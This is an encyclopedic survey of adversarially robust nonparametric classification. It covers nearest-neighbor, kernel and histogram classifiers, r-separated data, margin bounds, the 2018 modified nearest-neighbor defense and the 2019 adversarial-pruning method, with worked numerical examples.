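# Adversarially robust nonparametric classification on well-separated data

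## Background: classifiers that predict from nearby examples, and attacks on them

A nonparametric classifier labels a new input using the labels of nearby training examples. The simplest one, the nearest-neighbor rule, copies the label of the closest example. A neural network instead uses the examples to fit a fixed set of parameters, and can then classify new inputs without them. Adversarially robust nonparametric classification is the study of when neighbor-based methods still give the right label after someone deliberately makes a small change to the input. Much of the theory concerns data in which examples of different classes are well separated, because on such data a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust to such changes.

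### Attacks on a finished classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2018) describes an autonomous vehicle that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign after someone has defaced it too lightly for a person to notice. The best-known early cases were images, but *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) also cites attacks on speaker recognition and on programs that sort text by sentiment.

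These attacks happen at test time, so the attacker can change the input to a trained classifier but cannot influence its training. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, which for a nearest-neighbor rule includes the whole training set. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the predicted labels. The theory mostly assumes a white-box attacker, because a guarantee against an attacker with full knowledge also holds against one who knows less.

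### Distance, radius and robust accuracy

Whether a change counts as small depends on the metric. If an input is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness values of $d$ pixels, the two usual choices are the Euclidean distance and the sup-norm distance:

$$\|x-x'\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-x'_j)^2},\qquad \|x-x'\|_\infty=\max_{j}|x_j-x'_j|.$$

Under the sup norm, an attacker may change every pixel, each by at most the permitted amount. The set of inputs within sup-norm distance $r$ of $x$ is therefore a cube with sides of length $2r$, and its corners lie at Euclidean distance $r\sqrt{d}$ from the center. For images, this distance is much larger than $r$. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) lists 0.1 as a typical sup-norm limit for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. A change of 0.1 in every pixel has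 Euclidean length 2.8.

A claim of robustness needs to specify the metric, because a classifier that is as robust as possible in one metric may not be in another. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved this in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, using two classes that lie on concentric spheres. The best boundary against Euclidean attacks is the sphere halfway between them. As the dimension $d$ grows, the best boundary against sup-norm attacks gets closer to the inner sphere, and its Euclidean margin shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{d}$.

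Once the metric is fixed, two radii matter. The perturbation radius is the largest distance by which an attacker may move an input; whoever sets up the problem chooses it. The robustness radius is the distance from a given input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently, and so it depends on the classifier and on the input. A large robustness radius is not worth much by itself. A classifier that gives every input the same label can never be made to change its mind, so to speak, and it is useless. Wang and colleagues therefore measure robustness and correctness together, in a quantity they call astuteness and most of the applied literature calls robust accuracy. For a classifier $f$ and a perturbation radius $r$ it is

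$$A_r(f)=P\big[f(x')=y \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \mathrm{dist}(x,x')\le r\big],$$

where $(x,y)$ is a random example with its true label. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test examples correctly, and for 20 of those 90 some point within distance $r$ gets a wrong label. Its accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 70%. At $r=0$ the two coincide, and as $r$ grows robust accuracy can only fall or stay level. Zhang and colleagues work with the complement, $1-A_r(f)$, under the name of worst-case adversarial risk.

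Robust accuracy is harder to measure than accuracy. If an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so testing with any particular attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that the exact computation for neural networks is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The nearest-neighbor rule is attractive partly because its boundary is simple enough to compute robust accuracy exactly.

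### Nearest neighbors, kernels and histograms

Let the training examples be $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, with labels $+1$ and $-1$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, treat the common nonparametric rules as cases of one form, the weight function. Each training example votes for its own label with a weight $w_i(x)$ that depends on the input $x$:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(x)\,y_i>0,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

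The weights are never negative and add up to 1. They may depend on where the training examples lie but not on their labels.

In $k$-nearest neighbors ($k$-NN), the $k$ training examples closest to $x$ each have weight $1/k$, and all others have weight 0. With $k=1$, this is the nearest-neighbor rule, 1-NN.

A kernel classifier lets every training example vote, with less weight the further away it lies:

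$$w_i(x)=\frac{K\big(\mathrm{dist}(x,x_i)/h\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\big(\mathrm{dist}(x,x_j)/h\big)}.$$

Here $K$ is a function of distance, for instance the Gaussian kernel $K(u)=e^{-u^2}$, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weights decrease with distance.

A histogram classifier divides space into cells and takes a majority vote inside each. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyze a version that starts with one cube around all the training data and keeps splitting any cube that holds more than a set number of examples into $2^d$ equal smaller cubes, until no cube exceeds that number. Examples in the same cell as $x$ share the weight equally. An empty cell gets the label $-1$ by default, which turns out to cause problems.

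The rules can give different answers even with three examples on a line, one positive at 0.10 and two negative at 0.30 and 0.35. At the point 0.15, the closest example is positive, so 1-NN answers $+1$. Its label changes at 0.20, midway between the first two examples, so its robustness radius at 0.15 is 0.05. With $k=3$ all the examples vote and the answer is $-1$. A Gaussian kernel with $h=0.1$ gives the three examples unnormalized weights of about 0.78, 0.11 and 0.02, so the answer is $+1$. With $h=1$ the weights are nearly equal and the answer is $-1$. A histogram that starts from the interval from 0 to 1 and allows two examples per cell cuts at 0.5 and then at 0.25. The point 0.15 then shares its cell only with the positive example, and the answer is $+1$. The number of neighbors, the bandwidth and the cell size all control how local the vote is, but the boundary of 1-NN lies midway between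 examples of different classes, while the walls of a histogram lie at the midpoints of the cells it splits.

Decision trees usually use the labels to choose their splits, so they fail the condition on labels and are not weight functions in this sense. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) still counts trees and random forests as nonparametric methods, because their output also depends on labeled points near the input.

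The standard of comparison for all these rules in classical statistics is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the highest possible ordinary accuracy. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that an input at $x$ has label $+1$, the Bayes-optimal classifier predicts $+1$ where $\eta(x)\ge 1/2$ and $-1$ elsewhere. Its robust accuracy can be poor. Where the more likely label alternates over distances shorter than $r$, an attacker can always change the prediction by moving the input less than $r$. A different rule, the r-optimal classifier, then has the highest robust accuracy.

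### Why the classes must lie more than 2r apart

Suppose two examples of different classes lie 0.15 apart and the perturbation radius is 0.1. The point halfway between them is 0.075 from each, so an attacker can move either example there. Whatever label the classifier gives that point is wrong for one of the two examples. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021) write in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* that it is impossible to "robustly give different labels to points with intersecting robustness regions". If every region is a ball of radius $r$, two regions don't intersect only when their centers are more than $2r$ apart. The factor of 2 arises because each example needs a margin of $r$.

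The converse also holds. If examples of different classes are always more than $2r$ apart, the balls of radius $r$ around them do not intersect, so a classifier can give every point in a ball the label of its center and reach 100% robust accuracy at radius $r$. Such data is called r-separated, but the definition varies from paper to paper. Wang and colleagues (2018) call a set r-separated when any two examples within distance $r$ of each other share a label, so different classes need only be more than $r$ apart. Later papers require $2r$. Yang and colleagues wrote "at least 2r" in both 2019 and 2020, though the procedure in the 2019 paper also removes conflicts at exactly $2r$. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's formal definition (2020) requires more than $2r$. The choice between "at least" and "more than" matters only when two examples of different classes are exactly $2r$ apart, because the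 closed balls around them then touch at a point that no classifier can label correctly for both. From here on, r-separated means more than $2r$ apart, so a set that is r-separated in the 2018 sense is $r/2$-separated.

A classifier can be perfectly accurate on r-separated data and still be vulnerable to attack. The position of every example determines its label, so the Bayes-optimal classifier makes no mistakes. But ordinary accuracy doesn't constrain how a classifier labels the empty space between the classes, where an attacker can move an input. Two classifiers with perfect accuracy can label this space completely differently, so their robustness can differ too.

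### The margin of the nearest-neighbor rule

For 1-NN a short calculation settles this. Let $x$ be a test example. Let the nearest training example of the same class lie at distance $t$ from it, and let every training example of another class lie more than $2r$ away, as r-separation ensures. An attacker now moves $x$ by a distance $\varepsilon$, to $x'$. By the triangle inequality, the same-class example is at most $t+\varepsilon$ from $x'$, and every opposite example is still more than $2r-\varepsilon$ from it. The same-class example is sure to be closer as long as

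$$t+\varepsilon\le 2r-\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \varepsilon\le r-\frac{t}{2}.$$

So 1-NN withstands any perturbation of size up to $r-t/2$. For example, when $r=0.1$ and $t=0.06$, this bound is 0.07. After a move of 0.07, the same-class example is at most $0.06+0.07=0.13$ away, while every opposite-class example is more than $0.20-0.07=0.13$ away. The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it holds in any metric, provided that $r$, $t$ and $\varepsilon$ are all measured in that metric.

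The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. If the test example is at 0 on a line, the same-class example is at $-0.06$ and an opposite one is just beyond 0.20, the label changes just beyond 0.07. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved the same inequality in a different form: if every point of each class has a training example within $\delta$, and the best possible boundary keeps a distance $R$ from the data, then 1-NN is correct under all perturbations up to $\varepsilon$ whenever $\delta\le 2(R-\varepsilon)$. Prach and Lampert use the case $t=r$, in which half of the possible margin remains.

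The true margin is often larger, because the worst case occurs only when the attacker moves $x$ directly away from the nearest same-class example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also considered two classes on parallel flat sheets, where that example lies to the side. With Euclidean distance, the sum $t+\varepsilon$ then becomes $\sqrt{t^2+\varepsilon^2}$ by Pythagoras's theorem, and the margin becomes $r-t^2/(4r)$. For the same numbers, this margin is 0.091 instead of 0.07.

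The calculation extends to $k$-NN with odd $k$ if $t$ is the distance within which $(k+1)/2$ same-class training examples lie. After the input moves by at most $r-t/2$, these examples are still closer than any example of the opposite class, so they form a majority of the $k$ nearest neighbors. A larger $k$ therefore needs a denser sample for the same guarantee on separated data.

The full guarantee requires the test example itself to be more than $2r$ from every opposite training example. If only the training examples are separated from one another, as when someone has deleted the conflicting ones, the guarantee falls to $r-t$, or 0.04 in the running case. This affects a lemma in which Wang and colleagues give a robustness radius of $r-2\tau$ for a test example that has a suitable training example within $\tau$. Their convention uses a gap of only $r$, so the triangle inequality yields $r/2-\tau$.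 For example, if one training example is at 0 and an opposite one is just beyond $r$, the boundary between them is at about $r/2$, so the stated radius is too high for small $\tau$.

Robustness thus needs both a gap between the classes and a training example close to the input. When $t=0$, the whole margin $r$ is available, as it would be for an ideal classifier that knows the exact region each class occupies. Yang and colleagues note in their 2020 paper that 1-NN differs from this ideal on any finite sample. At $t=2r$ the guarantee disappears, even if the classes are well separated. When the classes touch, $r$ is zero and no amount of data creates a margin.

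The gap is a property of the data and stays fixed, but $t$ shrinks as the sample grows, which raises the question of which methods gain a larger margin from more samples. The calculation applies to nearest neighbors, but not to kernel classifiers, which always give distant points some weight, or to histograms, whose cell boundaries are set without regard to the gap. Prach and Lampert proved that, for certain tasks, a robust classifier can need far more samples than a merely accurate one. Neural networks have no explicit rule about distance to the training data, and experiments are needed to determine whether they use the gap better or worse than a nearest-neighbor rule.

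## 2018: how the number of neighbors decides robustness

A larger sample brings training examples closer to every test input. This increases the nearest-neighbor rule's margin if the closer examples have the right labels. Often some of them don't, because an input's position does not fully determine its label. Wang and colleagues analyzed this case in a paper first posted in June 2017 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2018. They found that the robustness radius of $k$-NN can shrink to zero if $k$ stays fixed while the sample grows, but that its robustness approaches that of the Bayes-optimal classifier if $k$ grows fast enough.

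### Three sources of fragility

Wang and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a classifier may have adversarial examples. The first is the data distribution, if the classifier would stay fragile even with unlimited samples. The second is a sample so small that the boundary runs closer to some inputs than it would with more data. The third is a bad algorithm, which draws a fragile boundary through data that would support a better one. They compare the effect of the distribution to bias, the error that remains with unlimited data, and the effect of the sample to variance, the error that comes from randomness in the sample.

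To make this precise, let $A(S_n)$ be the classifier that an algorithm $A$ produces from a random sample $S_n$ of $n$ examples, and let $\rho(f,x)$ be the robustness radius of a classifier $f$ at $x$. The robustness of $f$ at radius $r$ is the share of inputs with at least that robustness radius:

$$R(f,r)=P\big[\rho(f,x)\ge r\big].$$

The algorithm's distributional robustness is the limit of the expected value of $R(A(S_n),r)$ as $n$ goes to infinity. Its finite-sample robustness is a bound on the same expected value at a given $n$. Unlike robust accuracy, $R$ does not depend on whether the labels are correct.

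Despite its name, distributional robustness also depends on the algorithm. In one example from Wang and colleagues, every input has a 70% chance of being labeled positive and is otherwise labeled negative. Always predicting "positive" gives the best possible accuracy, 70%, and no attack can change the prediction. Yet 1-NN has a distributional robustness of zero on the same data. A low value therefore doesn't prove that the distribution rules out robust classification, since the algorithm may just handle that distribution badly.

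### A fixed number of neighbors

The zero in this example follows from a general theorem. Suppose inputs near $x$ have a continuous probability density, and the probability $\eta$ of a positive label varies continuously there and lies strictly between 0 and 1. Wang and colleagues proved that, for any constant $k$, the robustness radius of $k$-NN at $x$ then converges to zero as the sample grows.

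The proof for $k=1$ starts with an arbitrarily small ball around $x$. With enough data, the ball contains two training examples with different labels, because each example that falls into it has some chance of either label. One of these examples has a label that differs from the prediction at $x$. An attacker can change the prediction by moving $x$ onto that example, where 1-NN predicts the example's own label. This moves $x$ by no more than the radius of the ball.

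If $n$ examples are evenly distributed on a line between 0 and 1 and 30% of them are negative, the nearest negative example is on average about $1/(0.6n)$ from an interior point. That is 0.0017 for a thousand examples and 0.000017 for a hundred thousand. In $d$ dimensions, the distance to the nearest example shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$, which is much slower when $d$ is large. In ten dimensions, a hundred times more data reduces it by a factor of only 1.6. The theorem describes the limit as $n$ grows, and a real dataset may be far from that limit.

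A larger constant $k$ improves accuracy but leaves the limiting robustness unchanged. With the 70/30 labels, accuracy rises from 58% at $k=1$ to 69.3% at $k=25$, close to the optimum of 70%, because a majority of the 25 neighbors is negative at only 1.75% of inputs. But an attacker can move $x$ to a nearby point with different neighbors. As the sample grows, a ball of fixed size around $x$ contains more and more separate groups of 25 neighbors. Each group has the same small chance of being mostly negative, so eventually at least one of them is.

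Even slight uncertainty about labels can have this effect. By a classical bound, the error of 1-NN in the limit is at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the error of the Bayes-optimal classifier. If every input has a 99% chance of a positive label, $R^*$ is 1% and 1-NN is wrong less than 2% of the time, but its robustness radius still goes to zero everywhere, which an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal.

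### Where labels are certain

The proof fails when all training examples around $x$ share a label, since there is then no opposite example for the attacker to reach. Wang and colleagues proved that 1-NN is robust in such regions, and they bounded how quickly the robustness appears. Let $X_s$ be the set of inputs whose surroundings, out to distance $s$, contain only one label, with certainty. Then for any $t>0$, 1-NN satisfies

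$$E\big[R(A(S_n),r)\big]\ \ge\ P(X_{2r+t})-d_{t,n},\qquad d_{t,n}=E_x\Big[\big(1-P(B(x,t))\big)^n\Big],$$

where $B(x,t)$ is the ball of radius $t$ around $x$. The term $d_{t,n}$ is the chance that none of the $n$ training examples lies within $t$ of a random input. If one does, and $x$ belongs to $X_{2r+t}$, the earlier margin calculation gives 1-NN a robustness radius of at least $r$ at $x$.

The chance of a miss falls exponentially with $n$. If inputs cover a square of side 1 evenly, a ball of radius 0.05 away from the edges contains 0.79% of them. A sample of 500 misses this ball with probability 1.9%, and a sample of 1,000 with probability 0.04%. In higher dimensions the ball contains a far smaller share of the inputs, so it takes many more examples to make a miss equally unlikely. For a larger constant $k$, at least $(k+1)/2$ training examples must fall into the ball, and the chance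 that too few do also goes to zero as $n$ grows.

On r-separated data, all examples within $2r$ of each other share a label. For any perturbation radius $r'$ below $r$, setting $t=2(r-r')$ in this bound makes $P(X_{2r'+t})$ equal to 1, so the expected robustness of 1-NN approaches 1 as the sample grows. The collapse in robustness at constant $k$ is caused by uncertain labels, and it does not occur when there is a real gap between the classes.

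Many inputs fit neither theorem. An input whose label is certain may lie close to a region where labels are mixed. Its robustness then depends on its distance to that region.

### Enough neighbors for every ball

The standard way to make $k$-nearest neighbors accurate when labels are noisy is to let $k$ grow without limit, but more slowly than $n$. The vote then averages out the noise, while the neighbors stay close to the input. This condition ensures that the vote is right at most inputs, which is enough for accuracy but too weak for robustness. Robustness at $x$ requires the vote to be right at every point within $r$ of $x$ simultaneously, because an attacker needs only one point where it is wrong.

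Wang and colleagues proved that a $k$ of order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is large enough, where $d$ is the dimension. The theorem applies to regions that they call robust strict interiors. To define them, let $r_p(x)$ be the smallest radius at which a ball around $x$ contains a share $p$ of all inputs. The positive interior consists of the inputs $x$ for which

$$\eta(x'')>\tfrac12+\Delta\quad\text{for all } x' \text{ within } r \text{ of } x \text{ and all } x'' \text{ within } r_p(x') \text{ of } x'.$$

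The negative interior instead requires $\eta(x'')<\frac12-\Delta$. Here $x'$ is any point to which the attacker can move the input, and $x''$ is any point where $k$-NN may then find a voting neighbor. A ball that contains $k$ of the $n$ training examples contains about $k/n$ of all inputs, so $p$ has to be slightly larger than $k/n$. The margin $\Delta$ makes it unlikely that random variation in the labels changes the majority vote. With high probability, $k$-NN agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier and is robust at radius $r$ throughout both interiors. As $n$ grows, $p$ and $\Delta$ can shrink to zero, and the interiors then fill the region where the Bayes-optimal classifier is itself robust.

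The square root comes from bounding the error for all balls at once. There are infinitely many balls, but they can pick out at most about $n^{d+1}$ different groups from $n$ training examples. A standard result in learning theory uses this count to bound the worst error. With high probability, the number of positive examples in every ball is within order $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ of its expected value. If $k$ is large compared with this error, chance cannot overturn a clear majority. The bound is very loose for small balls, whose counts vary much less, and in 2021 Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed that $k$ only needs to grow faster than $\log n$.

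In practice $\sqrt{dn\log n}$ is enormous. The MNIST training set contains 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7, about 6,500 of each, with 784 pixels per image. If the constant factor in the theorem is 1, then

$$k=\sqrt{784\times 13{,}007\times\ln 13{,}007}\approx 9{,}800,$$

which is three quarters of the training set. However clearly an image shows a 7, at least a third of the votes would come from images of a 1, simply because there are not enough sevens. To bring $k$ below 1% of the sample, one would need nearly 150 million images. For 2,000 points in two dimensions the formula gives 174 neighbors, or 9% of the data, which is tolerable if the classes are large and compact. Wang and colleagues considered such values too high for practical use and looked for a way to make a single neighbor robust.

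### A modified nearest-neighbor rule

Wang and colleagues started by showing that 1-NN has a robustness radius of at least $r$ at $x$ if some training example $x_0$ has the label that the Bayes-optimal classifier gives to $x$, and every training example with a different label is further than $2r+2\,\mathrm{dist}(x,x_0)$ from $x_0$. Noisy data violates this condition almost everywhere. One can delete training examples until differently labeled ones are far enough apart, but one must decide which examples to delete.

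The published algorithm does this in three steps, and then runs ordinary 1-NN on what is left.

1. For each training example, it looks at the labels of nearby training examples. If the share of positive labels is at least $\frac12+\Delta$, the example gets the confident label "positive", and if the share is at most $\frac12-\Delta$, it gets "negative". In between, it gets no confident label.
2. It protects every example whose own label matches its confident label, provided that all training examples within distance $r$ have the same confident label too.
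3. It finds the largest subset of the training data that contains all protected examples and in which examples with different labels are more than $r$ apart. This is separation in the 2018 sense, with a gap of $r$ instead of $2r$.

The third step always has a solution because two protected examples with different labels can never lie within $r$ of each other. If they did, the confident label of each would have to match the label of the other.

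The confident labels also rely on a vote, but it needs far fewer neighbors than robust $k$-NN because it only has to be right at the $n$ training examples, not in every ball that an attacker might reach. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, $\ln(2n/\delta)/(2\Delta^2)$ neighbors are enough to keep the sampling error of all $n$ votes below $\Delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For the 13,007 digits, with $\Delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, that is 165 neighbors, compared with 9,800 for robust $k$-NN. The formula doesn't depend on the dimension, but in high dimensions even 165 neighbors may lie far away.

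On the 70/30 data, with enough examples, the neighborhood of every training example is about 70% positive, so for any $\Delta$ below 0.2 every confident label is positive. The algorithm keeps the positive examples and deletes the negative ones, which lie among them. 1-NN on the remaining examples therefore always predicts positive. The deletion raises its distributional robustness from 0 to 1 and its accuracy from 58% to 70%.

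An earlier version of the method, which Wang and colleagues presented in December 2017, did not use confident labels. It kept the separated subset whose surroundings covered the largest share of the distribution, estimating this share from additional unlabeled examples. Because such examples are usually unavailable and the best subset is hard to find, Wang and colleagues instead kept the largest separated subset in their experiments at the time. With two classes, finding this subset reduces to a matching problem on a graph, which can be solved efficiently.

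Because of the protected examples, the published method is guaranteed, in the limit, to be robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri object that the Bayes-optimal classifier may have poor robustness. In one example, the inputs lie on a line and their labels are certain. Positive inputs take up 0.08 of every stretch of length 0.1, and negative inputs take up the other 0.02. The Bayes-optimal classifier is always right, but it is robust nowhere at a perturbation radius of 0.1, so the guarantee does not ensure any robustness. A rule that always answers "positive" has a robust accuracy of 80%. This weakness of the guarantee is one reason Yang and colleagues chose a different target for adversarial pruning in 2019.

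### Experiments with attacks that were not optimal

Wang and colleagues tested their method on three datasets. Halfmoon is a synthetic two-dimensional dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. MNIST 1v7 contains handwritten ones and sevens. Abalone contains body measurements of sea snails, which the classifier uses to predict their age. On each dataset, they compared the modified rule with standard 1-NN and with an adversarially trained 1-NN, whose training set also includes adversarial examples with their correct labels.

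Wang and colleagues' white-box attack moves the test input a distance $r$ straight toward the nearest training example with a different label. For the black-box attacks, they queried the nearest-neighbor classifier to train a substitute, either a kernel classifier or a neural network, and then attacked the substitute, hoping the same change would fool the original. They measured how accuracy fell as $r$ increased. The modified rule was more robust than standard 1-NN, and they concluded that it "may have good robustness properties even for reasonable data set sizes".

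These attacks can miss adversarial examples, however, because the shortest way across the decision boundary is not always toward the nearest training example of the opposite class. Suppose that a test input lies at $(0,0)$ in the plane, with a training example of its own class at $(0.5,0)$ and examples of the opposite class at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1.1)$. The attack moves the input toward $(1,0)$, the closer of the two, but the same-class example is on the way, so the label changes only after a distance of 0.75. No same-class example lies between the input and $(0,1.1)$, and the true robustness radius is 0.40. At $r=0.5$ the attack would fail, and the experiment would count a vulnerable input as robust.

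Yang and colleagues later measured this error with an exact attack, which always finds the nearest adversarial example. They used sup-norm distances on features scaled between 0 and 1, and reduced the MNIST images to 25 features. For standard 1-NN on Halfmoon, the direct attack needed an average perturbation of 0.070, while the exact attack needed 0.058. On MNIST 1v7, the averages were 0.161 and 0.070, so the direct attack made the classifier look more than twice as robust as it was.

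The 2018 defense still improved robustness under the stronger test, but the gains varied by dataset. Yang and colleagues measured the gain by dividing the average distance to the nearest adversarial example with the defense by the average without it. This ratio ranged from 1.05 to 4.69 across nine datasets, which did not include Abalone. It was 2.00 on Halfmoon and 1.06 on MNIST 1v7. Adversarial training made 1-NN less robust than no defense on eight of the nine datasets. All these averages include only inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so they do not reflect any accuracy that a defense loses by deleting training examples.

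## 2019: pruning the training set and computing exact attacks

The 2018 defense deletes training examples so that 1-NN becomes robust wherever the Bayes-optimal classifier is robust. Yang and colleagues instead aimed for the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy, which they described in a paper first posted in 2019 and published at the statistics conference AISTATS in 2020. They proposed to approximate it by deleting as few examples as possible. They also introduced an attack that always finds the nearest adversarial example if the classifier divides space into few enough regions to check them all.

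### The r-optimal classifier

Take any classifier $f$ and a perturbation radius $r$. Let $S_j$ be the set of inputs that $f$ labels $j$ with a robustness radius of at least $r$. An example counts toward robust accuracy if it lies in $S_j$ and its true label is $j$, so

$$A_r(f)=\sum_{j}\int_{S_j}P(y=j\mid x)\,d\mu(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of inputs. Each integral is the probability that a random example lies in $S_j$ and has the label $j$.

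By the same halfway-point argument as for two examples of different classes, these sets cannot be closer to each other than $2r$. The highest possible robust accuracy is therefore the solution of

$$\max_{S_1,\dots,S_C}\ \sum_{j=1}^{C}\int_{S_j}P(y=j\mid x)\,d\mu(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{dist}(S_i,S_j)\ge 2r\ \text{ for } i\ne j.$$

Any sets that satisfy the constraint also yield a classifier, which gives the label $j$ to every input within $r$ of $S_j$ and an arbitrary label to the rest. Yang and colleagues call the classifier built from the best sets the r-optimal classifier. At $r=0$ the sets need no gap between them, so each input goes in the set for its most likely label, and the r-optimal classifier is the Bayes-optimal classifier. At larger $r$, including a region in a set helps only if the region adds more to the objective than the gap around it removes.

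Suppose inputs are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and each has a 90% chance of a positive label, except between 0.45 and 0.55, where the chance is 40%. The Bayes-optimal classifier predicts "negative" in this strip and "positive" elsewhere, and is 87% accurate. Always predicting "positive" is 85% accurate. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, an attacker can move any input in the strip out of it, and any input within 0.1 of the strip into it. The Bayes-optimal classifier is robust only on the remaining 70% of inputs and right on 90% of those, so its robust accuracy is 63%. The constant classifier's robust accuracy is still 85%. It is r-optimal here, because the positive set would have to stay 0.2 away from any negative set, however small. By predicting "negative" in the strip, the Bayes-optimal classifier gains 2 points of accuracy over the constant classifier but loses 22 points of robust accuracy.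 In the striped example from Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, where the label alternates over short distances, it loses all its robust accuracy.

There can be many r-optimal classifiers. Suppose inputs are again evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the label is always positive below 0.5 and negative above it. At $r=0.1$ the two sets must be at least 0.2 apart, so no classifier has a robust accuracy above 80%. Any boundary between 0.4 and 0.6 reaches this value. With a boundary at 0.6, the classifier is right and robust up to 0.5 and again from 0.7, but its ordinary accuracy is 90%, compared with 100% for a boundary at 0.5. The optimization does not account for this difference.

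### Adversarial pruning

Since the distribution is unknown in practice, Yang and colleagues solve the same problem on the training set, counting examples instead of adding up probabilities. They look for the largest subset in which examples of different classes are far enough apart. The procedure, adversarial pruning, has three steps.

1. Make every training example a node of a graph, and connect two nodes if their examples have different labels and lie at most $2r$ apart. Each such edge is a conflict.
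2. Find the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. In graph theory this is a minimum vertex cover.
3. Delete the examples in this set and train any nonparametric classifier on the rest.

With two classes, every edge connects a positive example to a negative one, so the graph is bipartite and the second step is easy. Suppose conflicting examples are paired so that no example belongs to two pairs. At least one example in each pair must be deleted, so there must be at least as many deletions as pairs. By Kőnig's theorem, the largest number of pairs in a bipartite graph equals the smallest number of deletions, and the largest pairing can be used to find which examples to delete. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm finds this pairing in time of order $m\sqrt n$ for $n$ examples and $m$ conflicts, which grows as $n^{1.5}$ if each example has only a few conflicts. For the 13,007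 ones and sevens of MNIST, even if every one conflicted with every seven, there would be about 42 million edges and $m\sqrt n$ would be about 4.8 billion, which a computer can still handle.

Kőnig's theorem no longer applies with three or more classes. If three examples from three different classes all conflict with one another, only one pair can be matched, but two examples must be deleted. Finding the minimum number of deletions is NP-hard when there are three or more classes. A greedy procedure can pick any remaining conflict, delete both of its examples and repeat until no conflict is left. It deletes at most twice the minimum, because even the best solution must delete at least one example from each conflict that the procedure picked. The remaining classes are as far apart as after an optimal pruning, but the additional deletions can remove much of the training set. On Halfmoon, one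 of the two-class datasets in the experiments of Yang and colleagues, the minimum was 43% of the training set, and twice that would be 86%.

The size of the pruned set also limits the robust accuracy of every other classifier on the training set. The training examples that a classifier labels correctly and robustly at radius $r$ have no conflicts among themselves, so they cannot outnumber the examples that adversarial pruning keeps. If pruning has to delete 43% of the examples, no classifier has a robust accuracy above 57% on that training set. The UCSD ML research group's blog post *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* therefore describes the deleted examples as the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

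Pruning separates only the training examples from one another, so the guarantee is weaker for new inputs. For 1-NN, the guaranteed margin falls to $r-t$, where $t$ is again the distance to the nearest training example of the right class. Yang and colleagues argued that a classifier trained on the pruned set should approximate the r-optimal one if the sample is representative, but they did not prove convergence. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved it for several methods in 2020.

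### Several equally small prunings

Six training examples are enough to show a weakness of this approach. Let the positive ones lie at 0, 0.2 and 0.5 on a line, the negative ones at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and let $2r=0.25$. There are three conflicts: 0.2 with 0.4, 0.4 with 0.5, and 0.5 with 0.6. The first and last of these have no example in common, so at least two examples have to go. There are three ways to resolve all conflicts with two deletions:

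| Deleted | Positive examples left | Negative examples left | Boundary of 1-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

The predicted label of every input between 0.2 and 0.7 depends on which of these solutions the matching algorithm returns. Choosing the solution with the widest gap between the classes would not help, because the gap is 0.4 in all three. A seventh example at 0.44 would break the tie, but the boundary would depend on its label. If it is positive, the only solution with two deletions removes 0.4 and 0.6, and the boundary lies at 0.7. If it is negative, the only one removes 0.2 and 0.5, and the boundary lies at 0.2.

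In 2018, Wang and colleagues considered keeping the largest separated subset but decided against it because it has "poor stability properties even for large $n$". More data does not always fix this, as the earlier example shows, with evenly spread inputs, a label that changes at 0.5, and $2r=0.2$. Adversarial pruning finds the window of length 0.2 that includes or touches 0.5 and contains the fewest examples, then deletes those examples. In a sample of 10,000, each window contains about 2,000 examples, give or take 40. Chance determines which window contains the fewest, so another sample of the same size can put the boundary somewhere else between 0.4 and 0.6.

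This instability hardly affects robust accuracy, since every boundary in that range is r-optimal. Ordinary accuracy does vary, from 90% to 100%, as do the labels that individual inputs receive. The protected examples of the 2018 method would not stabilize the boundary in this case either. With a gap of 0.2, they all lie below 0.3 or above 0.7, outside every window that pruning might choose. But protecting them does ensure that pruning never deletes an example from a region where the Bayes-optimal label is clear and robust, which keeping the largest subset does not ensure by itself.

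### The region-based attack

Measuring whether pruning helps requires knowing how far an attacker must move an input to change its prediction. Attacks on neural networks usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change affects the output most. Nearest neighbors and decision trees have no useful gradient, because their prediction stays constant until the input crosses a boundary. Yang and colleagues' attack instead uses the shape of the regions where the prediction is constant.

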